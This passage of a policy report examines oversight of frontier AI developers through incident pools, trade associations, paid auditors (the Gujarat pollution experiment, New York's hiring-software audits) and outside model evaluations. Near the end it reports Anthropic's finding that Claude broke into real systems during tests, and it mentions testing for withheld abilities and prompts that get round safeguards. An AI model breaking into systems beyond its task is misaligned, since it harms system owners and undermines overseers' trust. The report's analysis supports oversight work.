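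To interpret the number of reports about a model, regulators also need to know how much people use it. Eighty reports about a model that people consult a thousand times a month would be alarming, but the same number might be unremarkable for a model with a hundred million users. Only the developer knows how often people use its model in each field. It may also have received complaints directly, or seen the same fault in its own tests. Whoever runs the pool would therefore need the power to demand this information. A cooperative developer might share it voluntarily, but regulators most need it when the developer would rather not give it. Regulators would also need legal permission to share confidential reports about the firms they oversee.

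Once the fault is found, somebody must be able to get it fixed. The ten regulators could each order their own firms to stop using the model, but each would have to meet the conditions in its own statute, and some have no such power. If they all acted together, this might be effective, because the developer would lose customers in ten sectors at once. The developer's free chatbot would still stay online. An order to the developer would be faster and would protect people in sectors with no regulator. No British regulator can now make such an order on general safety grounds, though ministers have begun to look for wider powers. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 they proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government inspect AI companies and test their products anywhere in the world.

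A pool built from sector regulators' reports would also include only incidents that people in those sectors notice and recognise as the work of an AI model. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records from July, but it was filed as spam. The pool could have included the tip before October only if Anthropic had found it sooner and had a duty to report what its models do during testing.

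## Do trade associations raise or lower safety standards?

Companies can agree to tell each other about incidents even when no law requires it, usually through a trade association that the firms in an industry set up and pay for. Some associations have made a dangerous industry safer, while others have mainly made careless firms look respectable. The best-known evidence comes from the American chemical and nuclear industries, and it suggests that to improve safety, an association needs to inspect its members and penalize those that do badly. The main association of frontier AI developers does not appear to do either.

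### What an association can do with a principle

An association of market researchers could apply the UK's principle of appropriate transparency by writing a code that tells members to inform people when an AI is interviewing them. It could train researchers to follow the code, collect reports of interviews that went wrong and warn other members. It could expel a firm that kept hiding its AI interviewers, and the firm would lose business if clients hired only members. It could also lobby the government to narrow the principle.

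The Market Research Society, a UK professional body with 5,000 individual members and more than 600 accredited companies, asked for a formal role of this kind in 2023. *MRS Response*, its reply to the white paper, describes the society as a "secondary regulator". The society wanted a mechanism for trade and professional bodies to advise the government and regulators on AI in their sectors. It also wanted regulators such as the ICO to write joint codes with these bodies, and it offered to handle complaints about AI through its existing procedure, which is open to the public.

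The proposal would help in sectors without their own regulator. A small research agency may never meet anyone from the ICO, but it may well attend its professional body's training. But the code would bind only members, and a firm that disliked it could leave.

The society's response also illustrates the conflict of interest. It asked regulators to consider companies' commercial interests before imposing transparency requirements, and noted that organisations would want to avoid disclosing information that exposed them to lawsuits or regulatory action. An association with those concerns may write a lenient code. But the society also asked how the government would measure whether the principles were working, and warned that a change of political leadership could end them because they were not in statute. The ministers' letter of January 2026 left the principles out, which suggests that the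 warning was justified.

techUK, the trade association for British technology companies, has lobbied for better-equipped regulators. In February 2024 its chief executive, Julian David, welcomed the government's approach and asked ministers to get the promised money to regulators and start up the central team. Both requests would have made the UK system work better. He also wanted the government to identify gaps in regulation, but he stopped short of asking for the binding duties on developers that the government had floated the same day.

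### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the US chemical industry feared public anger and stricter laws. In 1989 the industry's main trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on subjects such as preventing pollution and running plants safely. The codes mostly described management practices and set no limits on emissions. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's early years the association expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

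Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register in which American factories report the chemicals they release. They weighted each chemical by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for a plant of its size in the same line of business. Without this adjustment, a large company would seem more polluting simply because it produced more.

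Companies that joined tended to pollute more than comparable companies that did not, and they improved more slowly after the programme began. The association could still truthfully report progress because the whole industry was cutting its emissions at the time, and the members' lag was visible only in comparison with non-members. The study does not prove that membership caused this, since companies chose whether to join, but it makes it hard to believe that the codes were doing much to reduce pollution.

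Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for self-selection in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013). Using data from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, a fall of more than two-thirds.

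One plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and reminds the public of Bhopal, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If so, the programme worked where members already had a strong reason to improve and mainly needed to learn how. An association of AI developers should then do better at preventing model theft, which hurts the model's owner, than bad medical advice, which hurts the user.

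Expulsion and outside checks seem to help with harms that members would otherwise neglect. Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade association programmes in *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (2003). They found that a forestry and paper programme that expelled members for breaking its rules did not attract the worse polluters. Responsible Care began requiring outside certification of members' management systems in the mid-2000s.

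Some of the better evidence on certification comes from a different scheme, ISO 14001, an environmental management standard that requires an outside audit. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones reduced their emissions faster than others, after adjusting for the kinds of facility that chose to join. ISO 14001 sets no emission limits either, so auditing management practices can apparently help reduce emissions. The title calls the sword weak because facilities did not have to publish their audit results.

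### How nuclear operators policed each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within the year, and every company running a nuclear power plant joined. Joseph Rees, a political scientist, studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title comes from the operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the industry.

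Every year or two, the institute sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other utilities. These engineers know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to mislead with paperwork. The team watches staff at work, examines equipment and grades the plant. The institute gives the results to the plant's chief executive and shows chief executives one another's grades at a private annual meeting. Rees found that this embarrassed the heads of badly run plants in front of the people whose respect they most wanted.

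The utilities also faced financial pressure. Their mutual insurer required them to belong to the institute and considered its grades when setting premiums. Federal law required every operator to contribute if compensation for an accident at any reactor exceeded that reactor's own insurance. Each utility therefore had a direct financial interest in how the others trained their staff.

Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and senior executives left the following year. In Rees's account, the institute was able to persuade companies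 because everyone knew the commission could force them to act.

Emergency shutdowns fell steeply during the 1980s, but it is hard to say how much credit the institute deserves. Every operator belonged to it, so researchers cannot compare members with non-members, and the commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The institute also keeps its plant reports confidential. That probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it means the public has to trust the institute and the commission.

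### What the Frontier Model Forum asks of its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Its director, Meserole (2026), told a US congressional hearing in June that it had six members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. Neither xAI, which makes Grok, nor any Chinese developer is a member. The Forum's *Our mission* states that member firms fund it through fees and that their representatives sit on its board. It also states that the Forum does not lobby, though its members may do so themselves or through other associations.

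The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the conditions a company must meet to join. The company must be able to build or deploy frontier models and must have published guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks. It must provide evidence that it reviews safety throughout a model's life, that these reviews "may lead to the delay or suspension" of a release, and that it supports outside evaluations. It must also commit to funding the Forum's work for at least three years.

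These conditions exclude developers with no safety process, but a company could satisfy them with a process that had never delayed anything. The Forum does not appear to inspect or grade its members, or to publish a record of which ones have kept to the conditions.

The Frontier Model Forum has done more on sharing information. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about weaknesses in models, such as prompts that get round a safeguard; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models; and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Progress Update*, published in February 2026, reported that members had shared all three kinds of information and used it to make their models safer. It did not give the number of reports or an example of a model that a member had changed or held back. According to *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly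 this problem*, an online comment, the full agreement was not public, so outsiders could not tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

The agreement could still be useful. If someone finds a prompt that makes one company's model explain how to culture a pathogen, five other developers can test their own models against it that day. No sector regulator could spread the warning so quickly. However, a model that tells patients the wrong dose of a medicine would not clearly fall into any of the three categories, and a hospital that noticed the mistake would not be part of the agreement. In a May policy paper, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) also discussed voluntary briefings for governments, in which the developer and the government would agree on what was useful to share. A government relying on such briefings might not hear about the incidents a developer most wanted to keep quiet.

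### Have developers kept their voluntary promises?

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models before release and protect them from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues (2025) broke each commitment into specific actions and scored the companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was 52 per cent. On protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, the average was 17 per cent, and eleven companies scored zero.

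The scores show that the public often could not tell whether a company had kept its promise, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies on reputation. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because a developer can guard its weights well and say little about how, and some secrecy about security is sensible. The sixteen also included companies such as Adobe and Palantir, whose main business is not training frontier models.

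At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would handle severe risks. By March 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. As with the British regulators' strategies, a voluntary request worked fairly well for getting documents published but less well for controlling the timing of a release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its safety report about three weeks later. That August some sixty British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and no body had the authority to settle the question.

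### The Dumfries House Principles

Developers helped to write another set of promises in late 2026. King Charles met AI leaders at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and the Ditchley Foundation, a charity that hosts private discussions on international affairs, then worked on a text with them in confidence. It published the result at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. The New Statesman's *Tech leaders agree to Dumfries House Principles for AI development* (2026) lists ten principles, which in paraphrase are:

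1. Human progress depends on AI.
2. Common sense calls for caution with the most advanced AI.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
4. People with power over AI have responsibilities and should have to answer for them.
5. Humans must stay accountable when the stakes are highest.
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
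8. Society should share the benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI should create more fulfilling work that supports human dignity.
10. AI should improve education for young and disadvantaged people.

*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) lists people from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon among the contributors to the principles. George Osborne welcomed the principles on OpenAI's behalf. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called them an "important initiative" (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). But contributing to a text or praising it is a weaker commitment than signing it, and *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the principles have no list of signatories and no means of enforcement.

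Ditchley described the principles as values and limits that people might use to judge their choices, and said it was not trying to prescribe a regulatory system. The principles may still influence a developer whose staff take them seriously. As safety rules, though, they are even less specific than the UK's five principles. A developer could test a model for one day or one year before release and claim either way to have been cautious, because nobody has the job of deciding what caution requires.

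### Do rival developers have enough in common?

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Frontier Model Forum in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Part of the industry | Every US operator | Six developers |
| Checks | Companies assessed themselves | Regular inspections by staff and peers | Evidence of safety processes on joining |
| Cost of a bad result | Very little | Embarrassment among peers, higher premiums, the regulator's attention | None made public |
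| State regulator behind it | An environmental agency that did not enforce the codes | A commission that could close a plant | Depends on the country; none in the UK with general powers over models |

AI developers have some interests in common. All of them would suffer if one company's model caused a disaster and governments responded with severe restrictions. They also cooperate against outsiders. In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google said they were using the Frontier Model Forum to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models, according to an article for business customers titled *Frontier Model Forum*. Sharing these methods protects their profits as well as the public, so it is weak evidence that they would cooperate when safety costs them money.

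Competition among AI developers makes the nuclear industry's approach harder to copy. In the 1980s most American utilities had a local monopoly and charged regulated prices, so an engineer who helped another company fix its reactor was not helping a rival win customers. AI developers sell to the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a competitor might learn valuable secrets. Each developer may also gain by releasing a model while the others are still testing theirs.

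Competition does not necessarily weaken a safety scheme that is already strong. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman found that safety improved at American reactors after utilities sold them to companies operating in competitive electricity markets. But those reactors were still overseen by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's insurer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Frontier AI developers would have to set up inspections and penalties while already competing with each other.

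On 15 September, OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes plans to launch it by early 2027, with standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight but went ahead without it when a draft White House order stalled.

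The developers planning an AI safety body have modelled it on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine or expel brokers, and expulsion generally ends a firm's business because the law requires most brokers who deal with the public to belong. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. An AI body without government oversight would lack the legal power that makes brokers obey FINRA. The developers have not announced what penalties their body could impose. Its coverage may also have large gaps at first, since 李 reports in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

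Insurers could supply some of the missing pressure by refusing to cover developers that fail an inspection, but only if insurers had enough data to price the risk and developers feared large claims. No law requires all frontier AI developers to contribute to the damages when one of them causes a catastrophe. Such a law would give each developer a reason to inspect the others, as a similar law did for the utilities.

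The threat of state action is also weak in Britain. On 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for independent testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). Developers can still fear regulators elsewhere, particularly in the EU, but a British minister who rules out a law gives up some of the influence that the nuclear commission had over Peach Bottom.

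Of the six safety duties, security is the one an association of developers is best placed to help with, because every member wants to avoid theft and can learn from the others' mistakes. The association can also improve the tests for dangerous capabilities and spread news of incidents, at least those the affected company is willing to report. Stopping an unsafe release is much harder. The developer would lose sales to its rivals on the association's board, and those rivals would have a commercial reason to vote for the delay. If the members agreed to hold back their models together, they could break competition law. The planned authority will deserve more trust if it publishes a failing assessment of one of its founders and the founder delays its model as a result.

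## When do private auditors report what they find?

The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning would certify outside auditors to check developers. Private auditors already inspect factories, company accounts and hiring software, usually for a fee from the firm they inspect. That firm can hire another auditor next year, so an auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote that in every market for outside audits they knew of, the audited firm hired the auditor directly.

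### When does honesty pay?

Suppose an auditor finds a fault that the client wants left out of the report. If the auditor leaves it out, it keeps the client, whose future business is worth *V*. But there is a chance *q* that somebody will discover the false report, and the auditor would then lose *L* in fines, accreditation and other clients. An auditor who cares only about money will tell the truth when

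*q* × *L* > *V*

If the client brings in £50,000 of profit a year and would probably stay for four more years, *V* is £200,000. If *L* is £1 million and the chance of discovery is 10 per cent, the expected loss is £100,000, which is less than *V*, so the auditor makes more money by hiding the fault. Reporting it becomes more profitable once the chance of discovery exceeds 20 per cent.

A government can get auditors to report what they find by checking more of their work or raising the penalties for hiding problems. It can also stop clients from choosing and paying their own auditors. *V*, the auditor's gain from staying silent, then falls close to zero, and even a 10 per cent chance of discovery is enough to make the auditor report, unless the client offers a bribe.

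Higher penalties work only up to a point, because an auditing firm cannot lose more than it owns. More checks help only if somebody can show that a report was false, which is difficult when two competent auditors could honestly disagree. Many auditors would tell the truth even at a loss, but a firm with something to hide can avoid hiring them.

### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. An auditor visits each plant three times a year, measures pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. The court's safeguards include barring audit firms from inspecting the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the regulator strike off auditors who file false reports.

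But the plants still chose and paid their auditors, and reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile factory. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 plants that qualified for this type of audit around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. For 2009 and 2010 they randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules had four parts:

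- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds.
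- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The results for airborne particles were striking. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of these plants as within the legal limit, but the colleges found 59 per cent above it. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously just below the limit, in the range from 75 to 100 per cent of it:

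| Share of particle readings just below the limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Colleges' repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The new rules made these false reports about 80 per cent less likely, though the table shows that some auditors still understated pollution. Several audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore came largely from firms changing their behaviour and did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

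About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules, mainly because they released less into the water. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, so the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. These plants probably cut most because they had the most to fear from honest reports. The regulator threatened closure or disconnected utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant's pollution was above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

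This evidence is unusually good because plants were randomly assigned to the new system. It supports the prediction that auditors are more lenient when the firms they check choose and pay them. But Duflo and colleagues tested the four parts of the new system as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that this part helped, although it began at the same time for every plant under the new rules. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also account for some of the average difference in pollution. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

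The experiment lasted only two years, and the colleges might have colluded with the auditors if it had run longer. The researchers tentatively put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300.

### What inspectors find in suppliers' factories

Many brands have auditors check whether their suppliers' factories follow a code of conduct on matters such as wages, hours and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied these audits. According to Human Rights Watch, its data came from a large auditing firm and covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

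Auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did, according to the researchers' summary of the study. They also recorded fewer when the team had visited the factory before, when its members had less training or experience, and when all were men.

These findings are weaker than those from Gujarat because nobody repeated the audits to count the actual violations. A team may find less on its second visit because the factory has fixed the problems from the first. Buyers may also pay for audits mainly where they expect trouble. Statistical adjustments can account only for differences that appear in the data. The result on payment is still believable because it agrees with the experiment. Human Rights Watch also gives examples of how it could happen, with auditors describing requests to delete findings or to pass on the more serious ones orally or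 in separate emails.

The results on training suggest that better incentives are not enough, because an inexperienced auditor with every reason to be honest may still miss a fault. The result on repeat visits suggests changing the team regularly, but new auditors need time to learn complicated work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing. An AI developer's training methods and safeguards would probably take at least as long to learn as a company's accounts.

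### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires private audits of some AI tools used to choose people for jobs or promotions. The City Council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. Employers and employment agencies that use these tools must hire an independent auditor every year to test them for bias by sex, race and ethnicity. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

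The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from each group. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool advances 100 men and 90 women. The selection rates are 50 and 45 per cent, so the women's "impact ratio" is 45 ÷ 50, or 0.9. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has complied with it, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

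In practice, employers decide whether New York City's AI hiring law covers them. The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters give the score and the interview equal weight can therefore conclude that it needs no audit, and only someone who knows how the recruiters actually decide can contradict it.

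In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audit reports and 13 had posted notices for applicants. These low numbers do not prove that the other employers broke the law, since some may not have used the hiring tools the law covers and others may have decided that their tools did not count. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer's silence is lawful.

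In the published audits, 96 per cent of the impact ratios were above 0.8. That looks reassuring, but employers may have withheld audits with worse results. An audit that shows bias could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that the researchers thought lawyers might advise a company that breaking Local Law 144 was less risky than publishing such evidence.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. Hundreds of hours of searching produced 116 audits, which covered only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies. More than half of the audits included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, because each audit reports many ratios, and most can be high even when one is below 0.8.

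Many of the published ratios were also less certain than they looked, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the sex or race of some applicants. If the tool in the example above had also rejected 100 applicants who had not stated their sex, and all of them were women, the women's selection rate would be 90 out of 300, or 30 per cent, and their ratio would fall from 0.9 to 0.6. Gerchick and colleagues calculated similar worst cases for audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing data, and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If the applicants with missing data resembled the others, 28 per cent of the ratios would have been below 0.8.

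Some auditors used invented data, which the rules allow when there is too little real data. In one audit, a computer function generated random scores for imaginary applicants. The rules also let an auditor pool data from several employers, so an employer can publish an audit that contains little or nothing about its own hiring. One auditor declared whether tools had "passed", and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have published the audits that their tools failed.

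The rules leave much to the auditor's discretion. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors largely decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

### Did the city check the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's account of the review, which covered July 2023 to June 2025, enforcement relied on complaints, but these often failed to reach DCWP. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, 75 per cent never reached the department. DCWP found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. DCWP had not consulted the city's technology office, which could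 have helped.

The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day, so an employer that skipped one audit for a year could in theory owe $547,500. If its chance of being caught were as low as 1 in 17, the expected penalty would be about $32,000, which could easily be less than the cost of defending a discrimination lawsuit. An employer that posted nothing may have been even less likely to be caught, since the department reviewed audits that employers had published. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) knew of no enforcement action under the law.

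DCWP has since accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations and agreed to use interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. These could help it test an employer's claim that the law does not cover its software. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported that the department's new commissioner, Samuel Levine, was emphasising the enforcement of existing laws. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, so at least some employers' lawyers now take the risk seriously. Penalties under Local Law 144 and a clear rise in published audits would be better evidence of change.

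### Which lessons apply to general-purpose models?

A government could copy much of the Gujarat reform for AI developers. A public body could choose the auditor, pay the fee from a levy on developers, and have a second team repeat some of the work. The government could also avoid New York's mistake of letting firms decide whether the law covers them. The EU and South Korea test whether a model is covered partly by the computing power used to train it, which is much harder to dispute than whether software "substantially assists" a recruiter.

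Paying auditors centrally would remove less of the conflict of interest in AI than it did in Gujarat. There are only a few frontier developers, and the people qualified to audit them may hope to work for one later. An auditor might therefore go easy on a developer even if the developer had no say in the fee.

A bigger difficulty is that the repeat checks in Gujarat relied on measurement. Two teams sampling the same chimney ten days apart should get similar results, and the law sets a limit on pollution. No comparable instrument exists for testing whether a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. One team might test for two days and another for two months, and they could honestly reach different conclusions. If the shorter test missed the danger, it would be hard to prove that the auditor had lied, so *q* would stay low however many checks the government ordered. It would also be impossible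 to pay auditors for accuracy without knowing the right answer.

Giving auditors a number to calculate is not enough. In New York, auditors could calculate an impact ratio in minutes, but the law set no limit on it, and the data sometimes came from other employers or did not come from real applicants. Gujarat's regulator, by contrast, had a meaningful measurement, a legal limit and the power to cut off a plant's electricity.

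Some parts of an AI audit are still easy to check. A second team can confirm which version of a model the auditor tested, for how long and with which methods. It can also reproduce a fault that the auditor reports, such as a prompt that gets past a safeguard. Confirming that no such prompt exists is much harder, so repeat checks should be better at exposing careless auditors than at proving a model safe.

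An idea mentioned by Duflo and colleagues might help with the rest. In a 2012 theoretical paper, the economist David Rahman proposed that an employer could test a monitor by secretly changing something and seeing whether the monitor reported it. A government could similarly give auditors a model in which it had hidden a dangerous ability. An auditor who missed it would need more training, and one who found it but kept quiet would deserve to lose the work. Passing would be good evidence that an auditor can find and report that kind of danger, but much weaker evidence about dangers nobody had thought to plant.

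## What can outside auditors and public testers establish about a frontier AI developer?

To find a danger, even an honest auditor whose pay does not depend on the developer needs access to the model, enough time, and a test that brings the danger out. Outside testers can now show convincingly that a frontier model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. Showing that a model can't or won't do harm is much harder, and few testers see enough of a developer to judge how it handles risk.

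### The steps of an outside assessment

Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot give an amateur real help in making a pathogen, and invites an outside team to check. A full assessment would have six steps:

1. Scope. The two sides agree which claims the team will check and for which systems. The company's own staff may use a version without the safeguards that customers get.
2. Access. The developer lets the team use the model, read documents and interview staff.
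3. Tests. The team asks the model for help with parts of the task, tries to get round its refusals, and has specialists judge the answers.
4. Review of company practices. The team looks at what the developer does with bad results, for example whether a safety finding has ever delayed a release.
5. Conclusion. The team reports what it found, how confident it is and what it took on trust.
6. Expiry. The conclusion lapses when the facts behind it change, for instance because the developer retrains the model or lets it search the web.

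Most assessments leave out some of these steps. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed practice up to December 2025 and found that assessors looked much more at what models could do than at how companies managed risk. Each assessment also covered a system at only one point in time, and companies often updated the system without letting outsiders test it again.

### How much access and time do evaluators get?

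In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access to a model into three types. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its replies, sometimes including its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect everything inside the model and retrain it.

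The evaluator also needs a version of the model that never refuses requests. If the public version refuses all of a hundred questions about a pathogen, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. The difference matters because someone who stole the model could remove the refusals, and a determined user might find a way round them. Testing the version that never refuses would partly answer this question. White-box access would help further, because the evaluator could give the model a little extra training and see whether a hidden ability appeared.

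Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had no more access than any customer. Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones for an unfamiliar model or to repeat tests that go wrong.

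Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model that is much more capable than the last one, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result. This scale is sensible, but using it requires someone to judge how much more capable a model is before it has been properly tested.

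Developers have reasons to be careful about giving evaluators access. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or details of how to defeat a safeguard, and one who works for several developers could carry knowledge between rivals. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks as other industries do, with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and rooms where auditors read documents on site. Newer technical methods would let evaluators test a model without seeing confidential information, but they are less mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial in which Anthropic and AISI tested one such method, using only small systems outside normal service.

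### Why examine the company as well as the model?

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against relevant standards. They argue that audits should focus mainly on the company as a whole, because a correct finding about one part can give a false picture of the rest.

An auditor may test the best-known product while a riskier model runs inside the company. The audit's findings may also become outdated if the developer loosens a filter or connects the model to a new tool, even if the model itself doesn't change. Parts that are safe separately may be unsafe together, as when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat does damage as an agent carrying out a long series of steps. A company may also secure its public service but leave its training computers poorly protected, and someone who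 steals the model from those computers can run it without the safeguards the auditor approved.

Auditors would therefore examine a developer's computing hardware and decision-making along with its models. Hardware records are useful because training a large model takes a lot of computing. If a developer cannot account for a large share of its computing time, it may have trained a model the auditor does not know about, or it may keep poor records.

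In a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. An outsider who only sent prompts to the model would have been unlikely to discover them. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be very low but wrote that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did, found three incidents. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Preparing for an outside check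 led Anthropic to the fourth incident, though it might eventually have found it anyway.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks sending prompts and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they "found no serious problems." Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this difference clear. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment in new methods.

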